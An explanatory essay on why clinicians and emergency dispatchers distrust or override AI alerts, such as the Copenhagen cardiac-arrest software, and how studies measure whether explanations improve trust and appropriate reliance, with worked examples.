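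*Harnessing artificial intelligence in sepsis care* notes that an alert can seem unnecessary when the patient does not yet look ill. Early warnings are meant to come before the illness is obvious, so the most useful ones can look much like false alarms when they appear. A nurse who gets one may check the patient, find nothing wrong and count it as a false alarm. If the patient gets worse on the next shift, she may never hear about it.

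### Doubts about what the model knows

Staff may also doubt that a model developed elsewhere, or on other kinds of patients, works for the people they treat. They often have little evidence that it does. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), Xu, Veillard and Kong reviewed 275 publications on medical AI and found that few researchers had tested a model outside the place where they developed it, or on new patients as they arrived.

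Although the Copenhagen developers trained their software on local calls, participants in one of Zicari and colleagues' workshops reported that it missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. It also missed more when the caller was not beside the patient, for instance because they were in another room or driving to the scene. Some dispatchers speak English or German as well as Danish, so they could follow calls that the software could not. Zicari and colleagues suggest an on-screen warning for such calls.

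Dispatchers also hear things that the model does not use, such as a patient gasping, or moving about and complaining. People in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp in a way that a bystander may mistake for normal breathing, and Zicari and colleagues describe this gasping as highly predictive of cardiac arrest. An earlier version of the software used this sound, but passing buses and scraping chairs made similar sounds and caused many false alarms. The developers therefore made the final version ignore background noise and use only the words.

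The German dispatchers in *AI in dispatch centers* emphasised gut feeling, what callers imply, and recognising emotions. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, reports similar claims from nurses and doctors about seeing a patient in person. These staff valued predictions most when the data were unclear and it was hard to know what to do. Both groups' claims are plausible, but nobody in these interviews had to show that gut feeling was more accurate than a model.

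### Blame and professional standing

If a dispatcher overrides an alert and the patient dies, she may have to justify disagreeing with software that gave no reason for its alert. Zicari and colleagues state in slides about the Copenhagen case that the dispatchers are liable if something goes wrong. In their article, they write that the dispatcher is always ultimately liable and must give a rationale if she ignores a true alert, and that the hospital or the manufacturer might also be liable, depending on national law.

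Fear of blame is a poor explanation for why dispatchers ignore alerts. Ignoring a true alert can lead to a death, whereas following a false one usually wastes some time and perhaps an ambulance trip. A dispatcher who mainly wants to protect herself should therefore comply, and Zicari and colleagues suggest that accepting an alert may sometimes be easier than refusing it. Fear of blame could still explain why staff resent a tool, or why they comply without trusting it.

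A threat to professional standing would explain non-compliance better. A dispatcher can benefit from an alert about a cardiac arrest she missed only if she accepts that the software detected something she did not. Zicari and colleagues suspect that much depended on whether the Copenhagen dispatchers saw the software as a chance to learn or as a way to expose their incompetence. The investigators evidently knew this was sensitive, because they did not compare individual dispatchers' performance, partly to avoid losing the dispatchers' cooperation.

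Publicity may have increased the distrust. In June 2018, three months before the trial began, the World Economic Forum said that the software could spot 95% of cardiac arrests, while Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised about 73%. The study of old recordings, published the following year, found that the software recognised 84.1%. Dispatchers who read the earlier figure would have seen an exaggerated claim that a machine was far better than they were at one of their most important tasks.

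Doctors react in similar ways. *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* reports distrust among users who felt that a system undermined their medical competence or measured the quality of their diagnoses. Some health workers also feared that AI would replace them, as did the German dispatchers. One dispatcher with 15 years in the job said, "I need to be shown that an AI can do my job." Dispatchers in another session said they would accept AI if it proved to be better, which is a reasonable demand for evidence.

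Their managers and the outside experts had more precise and favourable ideas about AI. Elsenbast (2025) draws on the same interviews in a doctoral thesis, *Entwicklung und Evaluation intelligenter Systeme in Leitstellen*, and concludes that qualifications, professional status and knowledge of AI predict a positive attitude. Thirty-one interviewees are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Managers may also view AI more favourably because it threatens other people's jobs rather than their own.

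### Poor introduction and missing reasons

Staff often know little about the tools they are supposed to use. Of the 80 Penn State doctors who were familiar with the sepsis alert, 36 did not know how to suppress it and 17 did not know that the advisor existed. Doctors could temporarily stop the alert by choosing from its list of reasons for not treating the patient, but nothing on the screen told them this. Some of their alert fatigue could therefore have been avoided without changing the model or its threshold.

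Copenhagen's dispatchers had training sessions and a pilot month, but it is uncertain how much say they had in the design. Zicari and colleagues mention workshops where dispatchers helped design the alert, but write elsewhere that dispatchers were not involved in designing the system. Both statements could be true if the dispatchers influenced only how the alert looked. Zicari and colleagues also wonder whether letting dispatchers help design the alert was a mistake, because dispatchers might prefer one that puts little pressure on them.

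More practice might not have solved the problem. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026) tested software that suggests questions to nurses who answer medical calls in Norway. The 22 nurses averaged 51 practice sessions with it before the final test with simulated callers. Their medical performance rose only slightly, from 6.83 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, and they became worse at finding out where the patient was and at making sure that callers understood the decision. The study had no comparison group, so their performance might have changed even without the software. Still, a dispatcher may have good reason to look at the screen less so that she can listen to the caller, even if she doesn't distrust the tool.

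Many people also want to know why a tool raised an alert. Zicari and colleagues think the lack of visible reasons may have contributed to distrust in Copenhagen, especially when the dispatcher and the software disagreed. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study of dispatchers who use an automatic system for assigning ambulances, identifies transparency and trust as critical to using such systems well. In *Was ist das denn SPELL KI im Rettungsdienst Hilfe oder Fremdsteuerung* (2023), Elsenbast quotes a dispatcher who thought AI was fine in principle but wanted to be able to understand it.

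It is less clear what people mean when they ask for "understandable" tools. *AI in dispatch centers* reports a demand for transparent AI in its summaries of the first two sessions, one with a mixed group of emergency workers and one with the head of a dispatch centre. Two later sessions involved only working dispatchers, 15 in all. The main findings from those sessions cover easy handling, clear displays and proof that the technology works, but not a wish to see how a model reaches its output.

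Some of these dispatchers also resisted a transparent tool, the fixed list of questions that many German dispatch centres use for emergency calls. Although dispatchers can read every question, some of the experienced ones found the list slow and bureaucratic. They sometimes sent the ambulance first and filled in the answers afterwards. Opacity can't explain their resistance to the list, although it may well add to distrust of a model.

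### Stated reasons and real causes

Interviews and surveys show what people think of a tool, but not which of their complaints change what they do. A doctor may sincerely blame false alarms for ignoring an alert when she really ignores it because it appears while she is busy. People also find it easier to tell an interviewer that a tool is inaccurate than to admit that it made them feel incompetent. Interviews may therefore overstate how much false alarms affect behavior and understate the effect of feeling incompetent.

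The questions affect the answers too. Hijjawi and Ssentongo gave the doctors a list of reasons, so the percentages are easy to compare, but readers learn little about reasons that were not on the list. The German interviewers asked about tools that most of the dispatchers had never used. People are not very good at predicting how they will use a tool they have not seen, and a dispatcher who demands explanations in an interview might never look at them during a call.

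To test whether false alarms cause overrides, researchers would need to change the share of false alarms and record what staff do, or at least compare the same staff before and after such a change. Few collect the necessary records. Xu and colleagues found measures of workflow or process in only 13 of the 275 publications they examined.

### How slowly experience corrects distrust

A dispatcher who distrusts a useful tool might be expected to change her mind once she has worked with it. But an individual dispatcher in Copenhagen got very little experience of the alerts. About 65 dispatchers shared the 2,581 displayed alerts over sixteen months:

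| | Average dispatcher, 16 months |
|---|---|
| Alerts on her screen | 40 |
| False alerts | 33 |
| Correct alerts | 7 |
| Correct alerts for an arrest she would otherwise have missed | 0.5 |

The last figure comes from the roughly 30 arrests in the alert arm that dispatchers would have missed without help, about one for every two dispatchers. The other correct alerts could at best save some time, so roughly half the dispatchers may have finished the trial without receiving an alert for an arrest they would have missed.

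Early impressions could also be misleading. If each alert has an 18% chance of being correct, the chance that a dispatcher's first five alerts are all false is 0.82⁵, or 37%. At one alert every twelve days, about 24 of the 65 dispatchers would have seen no correct alert in their first two months, and about nine would have seen none in their first four.

Suppose a dispatcher begins by believing that only 5% of alerts are correct, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen 20 alerts with one correct. A simple way to update her belief is to add the new alerts to those 20:

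expected share correct = (1 + correct alerts seen) ÷ (20 + alerts seen)

After the trial, with 7 correct alerts out of 40, her estimate would be 8 ÷ 60, or 13%, still well below the true 18%. She would need about 240 alerts to get within one percentage point of that figure, which would take eight years at the trial's rate.

The trial also made the software look less sensitive than it was. The software flagged about 85% of cardiac arrests, but the computer hid about half of the alerts at random, and the software was down for about a quarter of all calls. Dispatchers therefore saw an alert for only about a third of arrests (0.85 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.32). They had consented to the trial and presumably knew that some alerts were hidden, but a dispatcher who recognised an arrest without seeing an alert might easily have concluded that the software had missed it.

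These calculations assume that the dispatcher learns whether each alert was correct, but she doesn't always. She often learns during the call that an alert was false, but if she wrongly overrides a true one, the ambulance crew discovers the cardiac arrest after the call has ended. Zicari and colleagues report that Copenhagen had no structured way for crews to pass this information back to dispatchers.

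Informal conversation may not fill the gap either. Norwegian dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* said their workload left them less time to discuss calls afterwards or ask colleagues for advice. Staff must answer 90% of emergency calls within ten seconds.

Copenhagen's dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests despite an alert on the screen. These cases were the best evidence a sceptical dispatcher could have had that the software was sometimes right when she was wrong. But unless somebody told her what the ambulance crew had found, she could go on believing that the alert had been false.

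## Whether opacity itself causes the distrust

Many writers on medical AI assume that staff distrust prediction tools because they cannot see how the tools work. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, puts it plainly: people who do not understand a model trust it less, and people who do not trust it may not use it. *Application, performance and limitations of artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prediction*, a review of tools for facial pain, repeats the claim that clinicians may not trust or adopt a model they cannot interpret. Applied to a trial that finds no benefit, the full argument is:

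1. Staff cannot see the model's reasons.
2. Because they cannot see its reasons, they trust it less.
3. Because they trust it less, they use it less.
4. Because they use it less, the trial finds a smaller benefit.
5. Explanations would therefore raise trust, use and the measured benefit.

Both dispatch tools were opaque. The Copenhagen alert came with no explanation, and the Swedish model was far too large for a dispatcher to read. But the Swedish dispatchers followed its ranking most of the time, so staff can rely heavily on an opaque tool. Staff can also dislike a transparent tool. The doctors whom Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed at Penn State's medical centre in Hershey complained about a sepsis alert that displayed the criteria the patient had met.

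People may even rely too much on an opaque tool. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports a randomised trial in which pharmacists checked medications in a mock online task. Some had help from a black-box model, and they sometimes accepted its mistakes.

So staff can accept opaque tools and reject ones that aren't opaque. Opacity could still be one cause of distrust among several. These tools differ in too many other ways for us to isolate its effect by comparing them, so the better evidence comes from experiments in which everyone gets advice but only some people get an explanation with it.

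### Do explanations raise trust?

Explanations have had mixed effects on trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Nineteen examined explanations, and ten of those measured trust or similar attitudes. Explanations improved these attitudes in four studies, worsened them in three and made no difference in three.

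Jackson and colleagues conclude that explanations often increase trust, which seems stronger than those counts support. But two of the three declines came when an explanation accompanied wrong advice, where less trust is a good thing. They also counted anything meant to explain, support or clarify a model's output as an explanation, so the counts combine very different displays.

The type of explanation probably matters. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing or demanding ones can lower it or have no effect. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists whose explanations pointed to features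 of the particular X-ray were more accurate, and more receptive to the advice, than those whose explanations used typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so asking which type they preferred might not have revealed it.

People can also welcome an explanation without trusting the tool more. The participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tried software that suggests changes to nurses' shifts. They generally liked the explanations, and four of them said the explanations increased their trust or made them more willing to act on the advice. Eye tracking showed that participants did look at the explanations, and looked less at the shift plan as a result. But their scores on a trust questionnaire did not rise significantly, and they did not accept more of the advice.

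Clinicians in interviews still often ask for explanations. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, staff who treat HIV wanted to know why a model had flagged a patient as high risk before they decided what to do, although they differed in how much explanation they needed. Five of the heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought that trust grows slowly through continued use, and that explanations can support this process but cannot replace it.

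None of these studies tests the second premise directly. They test whether adding an explanation raises trust. If it does not, opacity may still be a cause of distrust, because the explanation may have been too poor to make the model less opaque. If it does, people may have responded to the mere presence of a reason. Psychologists call a justification that works regardless of its content "placebic", and *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* raises this possibility for its own participants.

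### Does distrust reduce use?

The third premise is less obvious than it sounds, because what clinicians think of advice can differ from what they do with it. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who have less experience with chest X-rays. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short description and advice that was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

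The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, while the other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. But the label made no significant difference to how often either group reached the correct diagnosis (P = 0.18 for the radiologists and 0.08 for the others), so the radiologists apparently followed the advice about as much with the AI label as without it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought.

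Both groups were fairly easy to mislead. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got every such case wrong.

This experiment tested distrust of machines more than distrust of opacity, because the label changed the supposed source of the advice but not its content. But it suggests that some distrust of opaque tools may be distrust of computers, which an explanation might not remove.

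A more recent pilot study, mostly of nurses, found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. Participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones.

Jackson and colleagues report a much stronger link between attitudes and use. In 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' initial attitudes toward AI predicted their acceptance of its advice. However, several of those studies, including the one by Gaube and colleagues, did not measure attitude separately. Jackson and colleagues inferred it from how people treated AI advice compared with human advice, so it would naturally match their behaviour.

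People who already trust AI probably use it more, but they also differ from less trusting people in other ways, such as confidence in their own judgement. Raising someone's trust with an explanation therefore may not change their decisions.

### Explanations when the advice is right and when it is wrong

The fourth premise, that lower use reduces the measured benefit, holds only if the tool's advice is better than staff's own decisions. If the advice is worse, ignoring it helps. An explanation should therefore make people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, and experiments that test only one of these effects can be misleading.

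Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model, they were accurate 73.0% of the time.

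The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only a model's predictions and 226 to see the predictions with explanations. Each explanation was a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model used. Each clinician got three predictions from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps revealed the use of irrelevant information such as low bone density.

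A 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also compared advice with and without explanations, this time written in ordinary language. Its results and those of Jabbour and colleagues were as follows:

| Experiment | Quality of the advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Standard model | Accuracy rose 2.9 points | Accuracy rose 4.4 points |
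| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased model | Accuracy fell 11.3 points | Accuracy fell 9.1 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Right | People followed 69.9% of it | People followed 74.6% of it |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Wrong | People overrode 40.0% of it | People overrode 37.7% of it |

Jabbour and colleagues found that heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have made the damage worse, had no effect, or prevented more than half of it. But even though they showed the model's mistake on the X-ray, clinicians were still much less accurate than they had been with no model. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

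In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations significantly increased the share of right advice that people followed. The change for wrong advice was small and could easily be due to chance. The experiment provided no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Whether such an explanation helps overall depends on how often the tool is right. If the differences in the table were exact, the change in correct decisions, in percentage points, would be:

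change = (share of advice that is right × 4.7) − (share that is wrong × 2.3)

Explanations would raise the share of correct decisions by about 4 percentage points with a tool that is right 90% of the time, but lower it by about 1 point with one that is right 17.8% of the time, like the Copenhagen alerts. The gains and losses would cancel out with a tool that is right about a third of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because the true effect of explanations on how people handle wrong advice could be zero and dispatchers may react differently. But an explanation that simply makes advice more persuasive is a bad match for a tool that raises mostly false alarms.

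Doctors who use large language models (the AI behind chatbots) seem to respond to citations in a similar way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares answers with and without a supporting citation across 736 decisions. When doctors had been wrong on their own and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% with one.

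Those differences are very large, but the citations may not have caused all of them. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to say the citation supported it.

In Jackson and colleagues' review, 13 studies measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. Three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found two in which people's reliance on the tool did not change when researchers added explanations or built it into the normal workflow.

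Some of the favourable results come from designs that could hardly have shown harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have looked helpful. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 doctors predicted how patients with lung cancer would respond to treatment, and their sensitivity rose from 72% to 87% with a model's help. But they received the predictions and explanations together, so the improvement may have come from the predictions alone.

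In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heatmap explaining the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The prediction accounted for most of the gain, and the increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

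Experience seems to matter too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts had no significant gain. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. Copenhagen's dispatchers were trained nurses and paramedics, so they may have been closer to the experts, although their expertise was in questioning callers, not reading images.

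### The dispute over explainability

The case for explanations in Copenhagen comes mainly from Amann and colleagues. They compare two imagined futures for the software, one where it remains a black box and one where developers add explanations. A dispatcher who could see which words had triggered an alert might notice a phrase she had dismissed earlier in the call, or realise that the software had reacted to unimportant words.

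Amann and colleagues also describe a circular problem with opaque tools. Staff have little reason to trust a tool until a trial has shown that it works, but the trial will fail if they don't trust it enough to use it. The researchers believe this happened in Copenhagen. Explanations might break the circle by giving dispatchers some way to judge alerts before the trial results are available.

The comparison can't confirm this hypothesis, though it is reasonable. Amann and colleagues say their second scenario assumes that dispatchers can work better with a system if they know the reasons for its output, and that assumption is much of what they would need to prove. They also caution that an explanation would have to be accurate, easy to grasp and tested with dispatchers. If developers had such explanations, they see no valid argument against including them.

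Their account of the black box is less convincing. They suggest that, without explanations, outcomes would probably be best if dispatchers followed the software in most cases and watched only for gross errors. But at the Copenhagen threshold, a dispatcher who accepted most alerts would treat between four and five ordinary calls as cardiac arrests for every real one.

Other writers argue that clinicians don't need explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts treatments whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had good evidence that it relieved pain. On this view, hospitals should judge a prediction tool by whether it is accurate and whether it helps patients. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, similarly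 calls better outcomes in real-world use the most convincing basis for trust.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin relieves pain whether or not the doctor trusts it, while an alert can help only if the dispatcher acts on it. She also has to decide about each call individually. She could learn from good validation data that about 18% of alerts are correct, but not whether the current one is.

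Explanations of single predictions are supposed to fill that gap, but Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods can't. A heatmap may show that a model used part of a lung without showing what it found there, and a doctor may assume the model found whatever she would have looked for. Jabbour and colleagues' results two years later fit this argument well. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* notes that critics of explanations recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve the same goals.

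Rudin also considers such explanations unreliable and prefers readable models, but people can still use a readable model badly. Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that users of a transparent model can be worse at noticing its errors than users who can't see how it works, possibly because they have too much information to process. A dispatcher in the middle of an emergency call has even less attention to spare than someone in an experiment.

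Part of the disagreement is about whether staff *should* trust a tool they can't understand, and experiments on behaviour can't answer that. A dispatcher could ignore an opaque tool despite having excellent evidence that it works, or trust a poor tool because its explanations sound sensible. London's argument is about good reasons for trust, not about whether dispatchers will find those reasons persuasive.

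Explanations also have uses that have little to do with trust. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians can use them to talk to patients or to justify a decision to colleagues. A hospital might want explanations for these purposes even if they didn't change how often staff followed the tool.

### What a decisive trial would look like

None of the experiments above shows what dispatchers would do with explanations on live calls. Only 2 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings, and most of the 45 dealt with diagnosis from images. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that clinicians may pay attention to a model in a standardised study but find it unnecessary at work, for instance if its output appears after they have entered an order. Hildt states that no empirical study has investigated why the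 Copenhagen dispatchers apparently did not comply.

To isolate opacity as a cause, a field trial would have to vary only the explanation. Both arms would use the same model and alert threshold, and alerts would appear at the same point in the call. Dispatchers in one arm would see only the alert, while those in the other would also see the words that triggered it. Any difference in what dispatchers did would then come from the explanation or from chance. The display should not include the model's level of confidence, because that could help even if the reasons did not.

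The investigators would also need to ask the dispatchers how much they trusted the software. If explanations changed both trust and behaviour, the argument that opacity causes distrust would look much stronger. If explanations changed only behaviour, the dispatchers might have found the highlighted words useful.

A third arm with meaningless explanations could show whether the content of the explanations mattered. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test in 10 cases, where researchers shuffled the software's reasons for its recommended insulin doses without telling the doctors. Shuffling explanations on real emergency calls would be hard to justify, but researchers could do it with simulated ones.

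If a trial randomised individual calls, as the Copenhagen trial did, dispatchers who saw the reasons for some alerts might learn from them how to judge the alerts without reasons, which would make the two arms more alike. Randomising dispatchers would mostly avoid this, but Copenhagen had only about 65 of them, and they vary in skill.

The trial would also have to be large if it measured only recognition of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who saw an alert in the Copenhagen trial missed 6.9% of the arrests in the analysis. If explanations halved that rate, the investigators would need about 1,300 arrests for an 80% chance of a significant result, even if they could randomise single calls without any problem. Collecting that many would take more than two and a half years at the Copenhagen trial's rate. Recording whether the dispatcher asked again about breathing after each alert would give an answer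 sooner, because every alert would count, including the false ones.

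## Telling a justified override from a mistaken one

A dispatcher who overrides an alert may be catching the software's mistake or making one of her own. The number of overrides can't separate these cases, because it leaves out whether the advice was right. Adding that information gives four possible results:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
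| Overridden | Under-reliance | Justified override |

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 judged reliance in roughly this way, by comparing the advice with the final decision.

But a decision that matches the advice may be one the person would have made anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people record a first judgement before they see the advice, and leave out every case in which it already matches the advice. The remaining cases can end in four ways:

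| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first judgement | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these into two scores:

relative AI reliance = (cases of correct reliance on the AI) ÷ (all cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice)

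relative self-reliance = (cases of correct self-reliance) ÷ (all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice)

A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this, partly because some of a tool's errors are random, with no pattern a person could learn.

### A worked example

Suppose a dispatcher sorts 100 calls into urgent and not urgent, sees a model's advice on each call, and then makes a final decision. Her first judgement is right on 70 calls and the model is right on 80. The figures are invented:

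| First judgement | Advice | Calls | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | Keeps her judgement | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches on 14 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Switches on 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her judgement | 0 |

Her final decisions are right on 78 calls, which is better than she would have done alone but worse than the model.

Researchers who saw only the advice and her final decisions would conclude that she followed 69 of the 80 pieces of right advice (86%) and 11 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice (55%). But her first judgement already agreed with the advice on 55 of those 69 calls and on 5 of those 11. On the 25 calls where she was wrong at first and the advice was right, she switched to the right answer 14 times, so her relative AI reliance is 56%. On the 15 calls where she was right at first and the advice was wrong,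 she kept her answer 9 times and gave it up 6 times, so her relative self-reliance is 60%.

Neither score means much alone. Someone who never changes her mind has a relative self-reliance of 100%, however good the advice. A simple check is to compare how often a person switches to right advice with how often she switches to wrong advice. In the example, the rates are 56% and 40%, a gap of 16 percentage points. Someone who switched at random would have a gap of about zero.

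This check casts doubt on how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted their own experiment. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right on half of the reviews. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they were mostly just sticking to their first answers. When the software also highlighted the words behind its advice, the gap between the two switching rates grew from 1.5 to 8.3 points, which is still small.

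Many judgements are numbers, such as the chance that a patient will die, and a person can then move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers often measure this movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a dispatcher first puts the chance of cardiac arrest at 20%, the software puts it at 60% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. For a yes-or-no decision, the weight can only be 0 or 1. In the example with 100 calls, the dispatcher switches to the model's answer on 20 of the 40 calls where they disagree, so the average weight is 0.5. It would be 0.5 however many of the 20 switches were mistakes, because the formula doesn't take into account who was right.

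### Following too seldom and following at the wrong times

The dispatcher in the example may fall short because she follows the model too rarely, or because she follows it on the wrong calls. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems by comparing a person's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

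This requires some information that she could use. Suppose the model is weak when callers speak a foreign language, but the dispatcher understands them. The 40 disagreements then divide as follows:

| Caller's language | Disagreements | Model right | Dispatcher right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Foreign | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The method then needs four results, each a number of correct decisions out of 100:

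- Always following the better of the two, here the model, gives 80. This is the baseline.
- Following the model on local-language disagreements and the dispatcher's own judgement on foreign-language ones gives 55 + 20 + 10 = 85. This is the best possible result with the information available.
- The real dispatcher followed the model on only 20 of the 40 disagreements. If she had chosen those 20 as well as possible, all from local-language calls, she would have been right on 55 + 16 + 1 + 10 = 82.
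- She was actually right on 78.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two could add to the baseline, here 85 − 80 = 5 calls:

reliance loss = (85 − 82) ÷ 5 = 0.6

discrimination loss = (82 − 78) ÷ 5 = 0.8

So she loses three calls by following the model too rarely and four by following it on the wrong calls. Encouraging her to trust the model more would recover at most the first three.

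If the dispatcher followed every piece of advice, she would be right on 80 calls instead of 78. Researchers might count that as a success, even though she would no longer correct any of the model's mistakes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often confuse relying on a tool with deciding well.

The example also shows that an override can be justified even when the model is better on average. The model gets 10 more calls in 100 right than the dispatcher does, but when they disagree about a foreign-language caller, she is right two times out of three, so she should override it on those calls. She will then be wrong on five of them, and the four-cell table will count these as under-reliance, even though she could not have known which five they were. Whether an override is justified therefore depends on what the person could know at the time. If the model's errors had no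 pattern, she would do best to follow it every time.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on it too much, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging when to accept the AI's answer. Their main calculation probably overstates what any person could have achieved, since it assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows whether the person or the AI was right on each question. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

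### When following an alert pays

Missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than raising a false alarm, so overriding an alert can be a mistake even if the alert is probably false, as most of the Copenhagen alerts were.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had heeded every alert in both arms, including the hidden ones. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses, each with an ambulance and a physician's vehicle. That is about 28 extra responses for every additional arrest recognised.

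The two counts may not cover the same calls. The 54 arrests match the number missed among the 654 calls in the main analysis, while the 1,519 responses come from the 4,283 false alerts among all 5,242 randomised calls. The main analysis leaves out about 300 calls with correct alerts. If dispatchers missed arrests in some of those calls, the number of responses per missed arrest was a little lower.

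Dispatchers had already sent a full response to the other 2,764 calls with false alerts (65% of all calls with false alerts), perhaps because the patients sounded gravely ill for some other reason. So most false alerts would not have led to an additional response.

The two counts together give 1,573 calls in which heeding the alert would have changed something. Of these, 54 (3.4%) were arrests, compared with 17.8% of all alerts. Dispatchers were evidently quite good at telling which alerts they could ignore, although the 3.4% is rough because it combines arrests they did not recognise with false alerts to which they did not send a full response.

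Whether they should have left those alerts alone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance of a cardiac arrest, given the alert and everything the dispatcher has heard. Let B be the benefit of a full response if there is an arrest, and C the cost of sending one for nothing. Following the alert pays when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

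which is the same as

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If responding to a real arrest does 100 times as much good as a needless response does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If it does only ten times as much good, the threshold is about 9%. At an average chance of 3.4%, following all of these alerts would do more good than harm overall if the ratio was more than about 28 to 1.

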